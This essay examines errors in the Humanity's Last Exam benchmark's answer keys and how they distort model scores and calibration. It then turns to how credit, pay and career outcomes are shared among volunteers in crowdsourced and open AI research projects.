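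The 5% is an assumption, but ordinary exams do have wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares language models on statistics exams, including 73 multiple-choice questions. Before the analysis, the researchers rechecked every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. That is 2.7% of the 73, and the check may have missed others. If 2.7% of submissions had wrong keys, a filter like HLE's would produce a set with about 12% wrong keys.

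*Beyond Accuracy* also shows how to use the selection effect as a test. If nearly all strong models fail a question from an ordinary exam, that is a reason to check its answer key. HLE's organisers couldn't use this test when they built the benchmark, because it would have flagged every question they kept.

### What the audits counted

FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, noticed odd answers when it tried its tools on HLE's biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025 it published an audit of the text-only questions in these subjects. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points.

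One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made about five atoms. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid, that some doubt it would behave like a noble gas, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It thought that requiring questions that models couldn't answer had encouraged trick questions like this one.

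FutureHouse had a stake in the result, since its own systems had disagreed with the answer keys. The margin of error, described as a 95% confidence interval, also looks too narrow. A simple random sample would need nearly 580 questions to be that precise, but HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry. The oganesson case is still convincing, and the organisers took the audit seriously enough to run their own.

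Phan and colleagues had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions again, and put the rate of disagreement with the published answers at about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They think this stricter rule is close to what FutureHouse did, so the two audits' results are closer than the headline figures suggest. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

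The number of objections needed to flag a question matters a lot. Suppose three experts review a sound question, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting by mistake. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, while the chance that at least two do is under 1%. Flagging a question after a single objection therefore catches more bad questions but also flags many good ones. A majority rule can miss an error that only one of the three experts knows enough to spot.

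The most thorough audit came from staff at Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the question, the answer and the explanation separately for all 2,500 items. Outside experts judged each part, and several models attempted each question eight times to reveal suspicious disagreements. Internal experts made the final decision. For questions that seemed faulty but fixable, two independent teams proposed repairs, and a further group chose between them, combined them or gave up. The results were:

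- sound as published: 668 (27%)
- repaired: 1,143 (46%)
- undecided: 689 (28%)

Fewer than 73% of HLE's answers are wrong, because many repairs changed only the explanation, which isn't scored, and others fixed formatting. In computer science, about 95% of the faults in question wording concerned notation, formulas or terminology. Undecided questions may also be sound, since Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and usually left questions from less clear-cut fields undecided.

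Some of the corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft the next words for the main model to accept or reject. The question was how often the main model would accept a draft if both models were identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because real chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, so the real fault was that the question didn't specify whether the answer should hold in theory or on real chips.

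Zhai and colleagues' test results allow a better estimate of how many questions had errors that affect scores. After the revision, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set of text questions and 38.04 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or 26%, of the total. The results for most of the other models give almost the same figure.

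FutureHouse's 29% is the share of answers in two subjects that published research contradicts, and that research could be wrong or out of date. Phan and colleagues' 18% is the share that enough experts objected to, and experts make mistakes. The 26% covers all text questions, but it includes corrections that may not have changed the right answer and leaves out any wrong answers among the undecided questions. None of these figures is the true share of wrong answers, which is unknown but seems likely to be between a tenth and a third. Even a tenth is a lot for a test that people use to compare models whose scores differ by only a few points.

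### What happened to the scores

Most models scored 7–10 points higher on Zhai and colleagues' revised set than on the original, but their order did not change. Of the seven models with published figures on both versions, Gemini 3 Pro came first and Grok 4.1 Fast came last. So HLE's errors distorted estimates of models' knowledge more than their ranking, though this may not hold for models with closer scores.

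The last column below is calculated from the others, assuming that 26% of the questions changed. All figures are percentages of text questions answered correctly.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, revised | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 | 46 |
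| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 39 | 14 | 48 | 36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 | 24 |

After the repairs, every model did better on the changed questions than on the unchanged ones, and the weakest model had the largest gap. The selection effect predicts this. A sound question got into HLE only if the models of 2024 could not solve it, but an easy question could get in if its key was wrong, and models can score on it once the key is corrected.

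Another possible explanation is that the people who repaired the questions, who could see answers that models had proposed, sometimes adopted a wrong one. Zhai and colleagues treated these answers as evidence and didn't assume they were correct, but their published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. That would require experts who had not seen any model's answer to solve a sample of the repaired questions.

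Wrong answer keys also distorted HLE's other main finding, that models are far too confident in their answers. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 on the revised set, so about a fifth of its apparent overconfidence came from faulty questions, including some where its confident answer was right and the answer key was wrong.

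Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists scores on the original questions for systems that can use tools such as web search. The highest scores up to June 2026 are 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview and 64.5% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.7%. Zoom warns that search engines have indexed copies of HLE, so a system may find the answer key instead of working out the answer. It marks entries whose developers mention some filtering to prevent this.

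A score of 65% is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, because 26% of the questions are faulty. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the answer key on a fifth of the faulty questions. A system that did the same and answered every sound question correctly would score about 79% (74% + 0.2 × 26%). A much higher score on the original set would be a reason to suspect that the system had seen the key, since that is the easiest way to match its wrong answers.

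### Attempts at repair

HLE's organisers began looking for errors after the release. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a public bug bounty for faulty or searchable questions ran until 21 March 2025. The organisers replaced the questions they removed and fixed the set at 2,500 on 3 April. They also had students audit some of the questions. The FutureHouse audit, three months later, still found many errors.

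The bug bounty relied on many people checking for problems, as LAION did when it published its image links. This approach suited HLE better, since anyone could lawfully read the questions and a wrong one harmed nobody. But a developer whose model scores 20% sees 2,000 failures and has no particular reason to examine any one of them. FutureHouse checked the questions because its tools specialised in finding the relevant papers.

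Since then, outsiders have mostly tried to make HLE smaller or cleaner. FutureHouse released a subset of biology and chemistry questions that had passed its checks. Phan and colleagues describe HLE-Rolling, a version meant to change over time. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE as a legacy test.

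Cleaning a public benchmark doesn't help with models that have already trained on it. HLE's private questions help detect this, because a model that does much better on the public set than on the private one has probably memorised some answers. Artificial Analysis has also moved towards withholding test material, and 60% of its index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. But outsiders can't audit a private answer key, so FutureHouse could not have found the oganesson question if its answer had been private.

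Models' confidence may help find the remaining errors. Zhai and colleagues found that models became 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points more confident once a question's faulty wording was repaired. An organiser could therefore ask a human expert to start with the questions on which strong models are unusually unsure. The signal is weak, though, and a wrong answer key on a clearly worded question might not lower a model's confidence.

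Thorough checking before release is possible but takes a lot of time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) spent over 31,000 hours on the 60 research tasks in *ASI-BENCH*, more than 500 hours per task. They started from over 1,300 ideas, went through five rounds of review, and made more than 2,000 revisions. Each task is a whole research project with data and scoring code, so HLE's short questions would each need far less time. Still, two five-minute reviews for each of the 13,000 questions that reached HLE's reviewers total only about 2,200 hours.

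If HLE's organisers had paid two experts $100 an hour to spend two hours each on every one of the 2,500 final questions, the 10,000 hours of work would have cost $1 million, twice the prize fund. It would have been cheaper to halve the prizes and spend the $250,000 saved on a one-hour review of each final question. Many contributors were also attracted by authorship, so they might have written almost as many good questions for less money.

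### What the crowd supplied

HLE's questions came from nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and they cover over a hundred subjects. One asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script, an ancient Syrian alphabet. Another asks which syllables in a line of a Hebrew psalm end in a consonant, according to the latest research on medieval pronunciation. Ten of the listed authors are from the Center for AI Safety, and a group that small probably could not have written both of these questions and the hummingbird question.

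The same breadth made some questions hard to check. Zhai and colleagues' experts mostly had master's degrees or doctorates in the sciences. Among the questions that did not pass the first check, over 92% of those in mathematics and in biology and medicine had sound wording. In engineering and the humanities the figure was under 30%, and the experts could not decide about most of the rest. The figure for physics was almost as low, which suggests that the low figures reflect gaps in the experts' knowledge as well as unclear questions. An open call can reach the few people who know a subject well enough to write a question, but those people are also needed to check one another's work.

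A benchmark has much less need of a crowd when any attentive person can check the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its nine authors, all at Google, could check the answer key themselves, which let them find a weakness in the top five models. These models got 96–98% of the prompts right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer groups of related prompts correctly every time.

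The Inverse Scaling Prize used a crowd to find ideas rather than specialist knowledge. The hindsight neglect task required no rare knowledge, only someone to think of it, and the prize gave many people a reason to look for such tasks. The organisers could test each idea on their own models without trusting the person who sent it. HLE's organisers had to trust contributors much more often, but they did ask for a name and institution with every question, so someone who doubts the hummingbird answer can write to the person who supplied it.

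## How is credit divided when dozens or hundreds of people contribute?

Many contributors to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) received no money, only their name on a question and on the paper. The organisers offered 550 prizes, so at least 400 of the nearly 1,000 contributors did not win one.

Credit matters more to volunteers than to employees because volunteers have less to show for their work without it. An employee whose name is missing from a paper still has a salary, a job title and a manager who can write a reference, while a volunteer may have only a Discord username. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) quotes someone who worked on a free software project for 18 months and got no attribution or thanks from its leaders.

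### Four rules for authorship

Projects set very different thresholds for authorship. *BIGBIO* (Weber, Altay and colleagues, 2022) describes a library for loading biomedical text datasets. The library grew out of BigScience and relied on a volunteer hackathon. HLE and the medical AI group MedARC also promise authorship for fairly small contributions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets a much stricter standard in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*.

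| Project or standard | Who becomes an author | What the rule encourages | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBIO | Anyone who writes at least three dataset loaders that pass the tests | Finishing small, well-defined jobs | Pick the three easiest datasets |
| HLE | Anyone with one accepted question | Finding questions that models fail | Reword a question until the models fail |
| MedARC | Anyone whose code helps the project | Trying ideas that may not work | Send in trivial code |
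| ICMJE | Anyone who meets all four conditions | Taking responsibility for the whole paper | Add a senior colleague who did little |

BigBIO's organisers had a catalogue of 174 datasets and recruited people on Twitter to write loaders, short programs that each convert one dataset into a shared format. Participants had two weeks, plus two more to finish up. Automatic tests checked, for example, that every item had its own ID, and an organiser then reviewed the code. By the end, 48 participants had written loaders for 126 datasets, and loaders for another 18 were still in quality control. The paper has 42 authors, including the organisers, so at least six participants did not become authors.

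Counting loaders leaves little room for dispute, but it gives the same credit for a tidy public file as for hospital records that need special permission to open. When the organisers couldn't open a dataset themselves, they relied on the contributor's test logs, which a dishonest contributor could have faked. Passing the tests also didn't guarantee that the data was easy to use. Weber and colleagues found that some datasets labelled a relationship "CPR:6" instead of "antagonist", which made it hard to write questions for a language model. They noticed problems like this only when they used the data themselves.

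HLE's threshold pushed people towards obscure subjects. Cesare Ardito, a mathematician who represented the University of Manchester, started with questions that a good undergraduate could solve and moved on to hard master's-level ones, but OpenAI's o1 solved most of those too. Ardito had more success with little-known theorems from a PhD on modular representation theory, though they weren't necessarily harder. Two of Ardito's questions were accepted, including a deliberate trap written after Ardito noticed that a model had guessed a similar answer without sound reasoning.

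Reviewers did reject some questions that relied on tricks. In *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), an economist describes testing models on hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of 3 is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ = 108. Some fairly small ones stumped every model, but the reviewers rejected the question as too simple. In their first audit, the organisers found that imprecise questions tended to come from authors with low acceptance rates, which fits the idea that some people submitted many questions hoping one would get through.

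MedARC gives credit for exploratory code even if the experiment never reaches the paper. Otherwise, volunteers would avoid experiments that might fail. Scotti excludes people who wrote no code and only came to a few meetings, as well as professors who only supervised a volunteer elsewhere. The paper lists authors roughly in order of contribution and includes a statement of who did what, so Scotti thinks adding a name takes no credit away from the others. That is true for people who read the statement, but someone who sees only the paper's title on a CV learns much less. A project lead who judges everyone's contributions and expects to be first author also has a conflict of interest.

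Under the ICMJE standard, an author must have contributed substantially to the design, data or analysis, helped to write or critically review the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the whole work. A core team could use these conditions to exclude a junior colleague by never showing them the draft, so ICMJE says that anyone who meets the first condition should get a chance to meet the others. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* says that the criteria are not always practical and that "honorary" authors who don't meet them are often listed anyway.

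### What happened to the names in *Nature*

The HLE preprint by Phan and colleagues names everyone at the start, under the headings "Organizing Team" and "Dataset Contributors". In January 2026, *Nature* published the paper as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, with a byline that lists only the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium.

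The individual contributors are still authors. An asterisk in the byline refers readers to "lists of authors" at the end, which give each person's name and affiliation. That wording matters for databases because, according to ICMJE, the medical index MEDLINE lists a group's members individually if a note indicates where their names are and whether they are authors or only collaborators.

University catalogues are less consistent. The record at RWTH Aachen University lists individuals as authors and marks the organisations as collaborations. The record at Institut Polytechnique de Paris gives only the three group names. The university library in Halle names one local contributor, Mikhail Kalinin, "and many others". A contributor who needs to prove authorship may have to point people to the lists at the end of the article.

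Ordinary contributors probably lost little recognition in later citations under the new byline, since other researchers already shortened the preprint's author list to "Phan et al." Long Phan lost more, because a citation of the *Nature* version begins with an organisation. The article names Phan and three others as the project's leaders but describes the consortium's work in a single sentence. Consortium members submitted at least one accepted question, helped improve the dataset, or assisted with evaluations.

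This sentence doesn't distinguish between someone with one accepted question and Hyunwoo Park, who had 14 accepted and won $500 in total. Park thanked a famous co-author, the mathematician Richard Stanley, for an Erdős number of 3, which means that Park is three steps of co-authorship away from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Co-authorship normally suggests that people worked together, but two HLE authors may never have exchanged a message.

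Two contributors wrote publicly that the *Nature* paper had surprised them. One, an economist, wrote in *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature* on Economist Writing Every Day that they understood why the core team hadn't kept hundreds of co-authors informed, although another very large project they belonged to was doing so. The economist wasn't complaining about a publication in *Nature*. The other, who wrote *Humanity's Last Exam has been Published on Nature*, had contributed two questions on transport engineering without knowing that the organisers planned a paper. This contributor learned of the publication from an email in 2026 and was delighted.

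Neither seems to have approved the final version, so they would not qualify as authors under the ICMJE standard. Their good humour suggests they were pleased to have an unexpected *Nature* paper, but it is weak evidence about how the other contributors felt. Approval matters because an author who has read the draft can object to a claim or ask for a correction. The article also declares no competing interests, although its authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models HLE tests. Asking each author to fill in a disclosure form, as ICMJE expects, might have produced a fuller statement.

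People outside the project can misunderstand what authorship required. The original call, Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, offered co-authorship for any accepted question and promised a higher place in the author list to people with more of them. University of Arkansas' *History Graduate Student's Submission to 'Humanity's Last Exam' Among Top Contributions* instead says that co-authorship went to "the top questions". Getting a question accepted was still an achievement, since most submissions failed.

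### Reviewing, moderation and maintenance

Some journals supplement the author list with the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which has 14 standard roles, including software, data curation, supervision and writing the first draft. Each person can have several roles. CRediT describes what people did and does not decide who counts as an author. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers with full text in a large database used it in 2024.

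CRediT has no separate roles for reviewing other people's contributions, moderating a community or maintaining software. But the examples Hosseini and colleagues now give for existing roles include reviewing data and results under the validation role, moderating under the supervision role, and maintaining code under the software role, so a project can credit most of this work.

Maintenance is harder to credit, because CRediT describes contributions to a particular publication and maintenance continues after the paper comes out. Someone who spends 2026 fixing a library that came with a 2022 paper has no new paper to appear on. The same is true of a moderator who keeps a Discord server usable for twenty projects without joining any of them. Even for work on a paper, many journals print the roles only as a sentence at the end, so databases can't easily add up what a person has done. The committee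 that runs CRediT says it lacks the resources to revise the roles.

Open-source projects have tried to credit work other than code. In *Which contributions count?*, Trujillo, Casari and colleagues (2021) studied thousands of projects that use All Contributors, a system that acknowledges outreach, fundraising, infrastructure and community management as well as code. They found that projects drew clearer boundaries around what counted as a contribution when they had to credit people explicitly. Somebody still has to notice the work and add the contributor's name. GitHub does this automatically for code, but a participant in *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* complained that its sidebar of contributors leaves out people who review code, sort bug reports or translate. GitHub has since started to count some of these activities on users' profile pages.

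### Losing an idea to a faster group

Volunteers who discuss their work in public can also lose credit to outsiders who publish their ideas first, which researchers call scooping. Phang and colleagues call this a "significant concern" for EleutherAI, because a company or a rich university group can read about an idea on the server and run the experiments sooner. EleutherAI has tried to correct the record by blogging about findings it doesn't write up as papers and by citing its own tweets. Phang and colleagues admit that this doesn't always work, but consider the loss an "acceptable sacrifice" for the benefits of openness.

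Scotti thinks scooping is unlikely, partly because a public code repository keeps a dated history that can show who did the work first. MedARC is still adding some safeguards:

- some code stays private until the preprint is out, though anyone who asks can see it, so the group has a rough idea of who has looked
- contributors sign an agreement about the code's licence
- volunteers who use the shared compute sign a contract that forbids using it for outside projects or to scoop the group

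Scotti has also tried hiding a public repository for the last month or two before a preprint.

Neither side has counted cases, and the two sides are partly worried about different things. A dated repository is good evidence against someone who copies code, but much less useful against someone who takes an idea from a chat and writes their own code. This is especially so because groups often have the same idea independently, as the AI Safety Camp team and Apollo Research seem to have done with deception probes. The risk is probably higher for research on language models, where many groups can test an idea within days, than for MedARC's brain-scan research, which fewer groups are equipped to do.

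Open discussion benefits everyone on EleutherAI's server, and the trade-off may be a good one for the group, but a student whose idea appears in somebody else's paper may lose their only publication that year. A group could reduce this risk by helping newcomers post a short, dated write-up as soon as they have a result.

### Do open calls exploit cheap expert labour?

Some people object that open calls let well-funded organisers get expert work for very little money. An economist writing in Economist Writing Every Day thought HLE's $500,000 in prizes "incredibly generous" until Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.8 billion in June 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, since HLE was only a small part of Scale AI's business.

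The hourly rate is a better measure. If each of the 70,000 logged attempts at a question took 20 minutes, contributors spent about 23,000 hours, and the prizes come to about $21 an hour. If each took an hour, the rate falls to $7. Both rates are far below what a company would normally pay people with doctorates. The money was also divided very unevenly, with half going to 50 questions. Park's $500 for 14 accepted questions is about $36 each.

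The main reply is that contributors knew the terms and got other things they wanted. Ardito liked the prizes and co-authorship, thought the organisers cared more about quality than quantity, and enjoyed testing five models side by side, some of which cost money elsewhere. The economist valued learning what the models could do and being named on "an important paper". Most contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, so they probably didn't depend on the money. The organisers also made the 2,500 public questions free for anyone to use, including Scale AI's competitors.

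I find this reply mostly convincing for people whose questions were accepted, but less so for everyone else who tried. Of the 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, fewer than one in five made it into the public set. Some of the others went into the private set, which also earned authorship, but a person could spend several evenings writing questions that passed the model test and still get neither money nor credit.

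The objection also applies to ongoing volunteer groups backed by a company. Sophont, a medical AI company, pays for MedARC's shared compute and considers its best volunteers for jobs. Scotti says that volunteers are "essentially providing free labor" and that project leads should be grateful for it. In return, the volunteers get compute, experience and authorship, and they can leave at any time. Sophont gets research and can assess possible employees before paying them.

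## Does volunteer research lead to jobs in AI labs and safety organisations?

A MedARC volunteer can give Sophont more evidence of their ability than most job applicants can give an employer. Some volunteers clearly get hired through their volunteer work, but it is much harder to tell how many would have found similar jobs anyway.

### What employers look for

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They learned most about a candidate by working with that person, or from a strong recommendation by someone they trusted. Credentials, interviews and even publications counted for less. A bad hire wastes the little time experienced researchers have to supervise juniors. Ordinary academic references don't help much because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

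A volunteer's public record gives employers some evidence of ability, since they can read the code and see how the volunteer responded to criticism. But a reference is most useful when the employer knows the person who wrote it, so someone who volunteers for a well-known researcher probably gains more than someone who does equally good work on an obscure project.

In 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS concluded that contacts and credentials mattered more than skill. Together they were mentioned more often, although skill was the most common single answer. MATS pays its participants and selects them strictly, so these proportions may not hold for volunteers.

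Volunteers sometimes meet their future employer directly. Sami Jawhar, a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, came to a hackathon that Apart Research ran with METR in March 2024. According to Apart, he joined METR's technical staff largely because of the event. He later co-authored DarkBench.

Volunteers have a better chance at research jobs than at jobs building safety methods into an AI company's products, especially if they know how to test models. According to Teichman, the leading companies fill the product jobs mainly with their own engineers, because the work takes senior software skills and nobody can practise it elsewhere.

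### Four of the GPT-NeoX-20B authors

Sid Black and 16 colleagues finished one of the best-known volunteer projects at EleutherAI. Black and Connor Leahy then left to run Conjecture, an alignment company they founded with Gabriel Alfour in 2022. The EA Forum's page on Conjecture describes its early staff as mostly former EleutherAI members, so several volunteers went on to work for a fellow volunteer. The UK government's AI Security Institute now lists Black as a research engineer, and MATS describes his work there as building tests of how autonomously AI agents can act. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Stella Biderman and Shivanshu Purohit stayed to help run EleutherAI's new institute.

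Two of these four authors joined a start-up and then moved to other safety organisations, and two took over the nonprofit that grew out of their volunteer group. Four people are too few to show what share of the 17 went to AI labs, start-ups, safety organisations or universities. All four held leading roles, so they probably had better prospects than a co-author who wrote one part of the code.

EleutherAI wrote in 2023 that many core members had taken jobs elsewhere or started organisations. It didn't say how many contributors had looked for research jobs and failed to find one.

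### What the follow-up studies found

Several programmes have tried to track their participants more systematically. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay also looked up the alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and the one run by Apart.

| Evidence | People covered | Response rate | Result | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, survey | 24 | About 10% | 4 called the camp pivotal to starting alignment research | Nine in ten participants |
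| AI Safety Camp, tracking | 101 from three camps | No survey | 21 published on AI for the first time after the camp | Participants in other camps |
| Apart Research, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 30 job placements | Many people at local hackathon sites |
| EleutherAI's 2025 summer programme | People who finished | Not stated | Some credited it with a job or fellowship | 43 people who dropped out |
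| MATS, 2024 | 72 | 46% | 78% worked on alignment | More than half of alumni |
| Clay's nine fellowships | 647 | No survey | About 80% still worked in AI safety | People who didn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn |

The AI Safety Camp figures come from Holton and Yagudin, whom the camp's organisers paid $10,000 for the assessment. They didn't count papers from the camp project or its sequels. From the 21 people who began to publish, they removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

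Holton and Yagudin put the true conversion rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. Chance variation alone would give about that range for eight of 101 respondents, so their estimate leaves almost no room for mistakes about who would have joined the field anyway. If the camp converted none of the people who didn't answer the survey, the survey's figure falls to 1.6%. The assessment gives Gavin Leech as its example of a typical researcher produced by the camp, and he co-founded Arb Research, which carried out the assessment.

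At 5–10%, each new researcher costs the camp roughly $12,000–30,000. This compares well with the $53,000 a year that one charitable fund typically pays people to train themselves, but these grants often go to people at a later stage.

The evidence from Apart and EleutherAI is weaker. If all 30 of Apart's placements were among its 105 fellows, 29% of fellows found jobs, but 30 is about 0.6% of the more than 5,000 hackathon participants. JaimeRV admits that Apart kept limited data on its local sites, so it may have missed some placements. EleutherAI reports that its summer programme helped people find jobs, enter fellowships or do better in their current work, but doesn't say how many.

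Only 46% of alumni responded to MATS's 2024 survey, and 78% of those respondents worked on alignment, as the table shows. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if they all did. The 78% also includes 29 percentage points for independent researchers, who may have been living on grants or savings rather than employed.

Programmes can double-count careers as well as papers. One commenter on Holton and Yagudin's assessment had left a job and spent four months learning and working on a camp project. The commenter joined EleutherAI's server because the project's mentors spent a lot of time there. They then attended MATS twice, and were living on research funding by the time of the comment. The camp, EleutherAI and MATS could each count this person as a success. In Clay's data, 9 of Apart's 52 alumni went on to another fellowship.

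### Selection or training?

People who finish unpaid research projects are unusually able and motivated, so many of them would do well without any programme. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places in a programme that teaches nobody anything. Of these, 200 are strong applicants who each have a 60% chance of finding a safety job whatever happens, and the other 800 have a 5% chance. The organisers give 80 places to strong applicants and 20 to others:

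- accepted: 80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.05 = 49 jobs among 100 people, or 49%
- rejected: 120 × 0.6 + 780 × 0.05 = 111 jobs among 900 people, or 12%

The programme could truthfully advertise that its alumni were four times as likely to get a safety job as the people it rejected, even though it had no effect on whether anyone got one. The figure would probably be higher if it counted only people who finished.

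Open projects select people too. People who pass MedARC's trial task, which Scotti calls "gatekeeping", have already shown some of what an employer wants.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and argues that people this motivated were the most likely to enter the field anyway. This selection effect is probably stronger in unpaid programmes, where every participant is willing to work for nothing.

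A better test would compare applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. Selectors can't reliably rank applicants whose scores are this close. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers, the two who later did best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If applicants just above the cutoff are more likely to work full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably caused the difference. Most programmes already have the scores, and evaluators could find many applicants' later jobs online, though they would need consent or another legal basis to use the data.

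The main obstacle is small sample size. Suppose 40% of people just above the cutoff find safety jobs, compared with 30% of those just below it. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or 9.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a ten-point gap. A study would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, so programmes would have to pool their data.

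EleutherAI rejected more than 350 applicants in 2025 after a "somewhat chaotic review process". If it kept scores, a study could compare the later careers of applicants just above and just below the cut. The chaotic review would make this comparison fairer, because the two groups would differ less in ability. EleutherAI's Discord server has no rejected applicants to use as a comparison group, since anyone can join.

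The comparison would still measure only what a programme does for borderline applicants, while most of the benefit may come from two or three exceptional people, though they are also the most likely to succeed without help. Some rejected applicants will also join a different programme, which makes the first one look less useful. And even if a programme gets someone a job, the employer might otherwise have hired somebody equally good. MATS replies that it mainly tries to get strong people into the field sooner. Evaluators could test that by comparing how long each group takes to find a first job.

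### The junior job market in 2026

Junior researchers are plentiful in 2026, so it matters a great deal whether the employer had another good candidate. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000–2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships this year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The field is short of senior researchers who can work independently and mentor others.

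*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open jobs at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Eleven advertisements specified a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. Most of the other titles gave no sign of seniority, so juniors may have had a chance at some of those jobs. The count also leaves out jobs that organisations fill through contacts without advertising, where former volunteers should have an advantage.

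AI agents are likely to make it harder for juniors to find work. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Juniors often accept badly designed code from an agent when an experienced engineer would notice the problem. A volunteer who only runs experiments someone else designed may therefore learn a skill that is losing value. Choosing a question and deciding whether a result is believable are better preparation, but an inexperienced volunteer rarely gets to do either on a large project.

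### Does it help safety if volunteers join frontier labs?

Some volunteers end up at the companies that build the most advanced models. Supporters argue that safety methods have to work inside real products, and that only the companies' own staff can make that happen. Critics worry that former volunteers will help these companies build more capable models. One commenter on Clay's post called the companies "the ones creating the risks" and asked how many alumni now did capabilities work there.

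Few alumni are known to work on capabilities. In the 2024 MATS survey, one respondent (1.4%) did. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows (4.5%) were at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety, though some of them may work on security or policy. However, alumni who moved into capabilities may be less willing to answer a safety programme's survey. Research by a safety team can also make a model more useful, and Holton and Yagudin note that it is often unclear how much a piece of work adds to safety and how much to capabilities.

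These figures give little support to the claim that safety programmes mainly supply capabilities teams. They can't show whether the lab jobs help overall, because that depends on what people would have done instead. A lab hiring a safety researcher is a gain for safety if that person would otherwise have joined its capabilities team, but it may be a loss if they would have tested the lab's models for an independent organisation.

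### Who can afford to start unpaid?

Unpaid programmes can be easier to enter than paid ones. JaimeRV argues that weekend hackathons let people try safety research without moving or interrupting their careers, and an AI Safety Camp organiser makes a similar case for part-time, online projects. Paid programmes reject most applicants. For example, MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026.

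Applying for a paid place is also unpaid work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one MATS application, including a coding test and a work test, without getting an offer. About 600 people could reach the last stage of the summer 2026 selection. If each of them spent 22 hours, their combined time would come to 110 hours for every place, close to the 120-hour minimum for an Apart fellowship.

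Months of unpaid research are much harder to afford than a weekend. When EleutherAI became a nonprofit, it said that doing research on top of a 40-hour job was unsustainable for most contributors. 30% of MATS alumni would have come without a stipend, which suggests that many of the other 70% needed the money, or at least wouldn't have come without it. Surveys of participants in unpaid programmes can't show how many people couldn't afford to join. The shortage of junior jobs makes this worse, because people who need a second or third unpaid programme before getting hired go without pay for longer.

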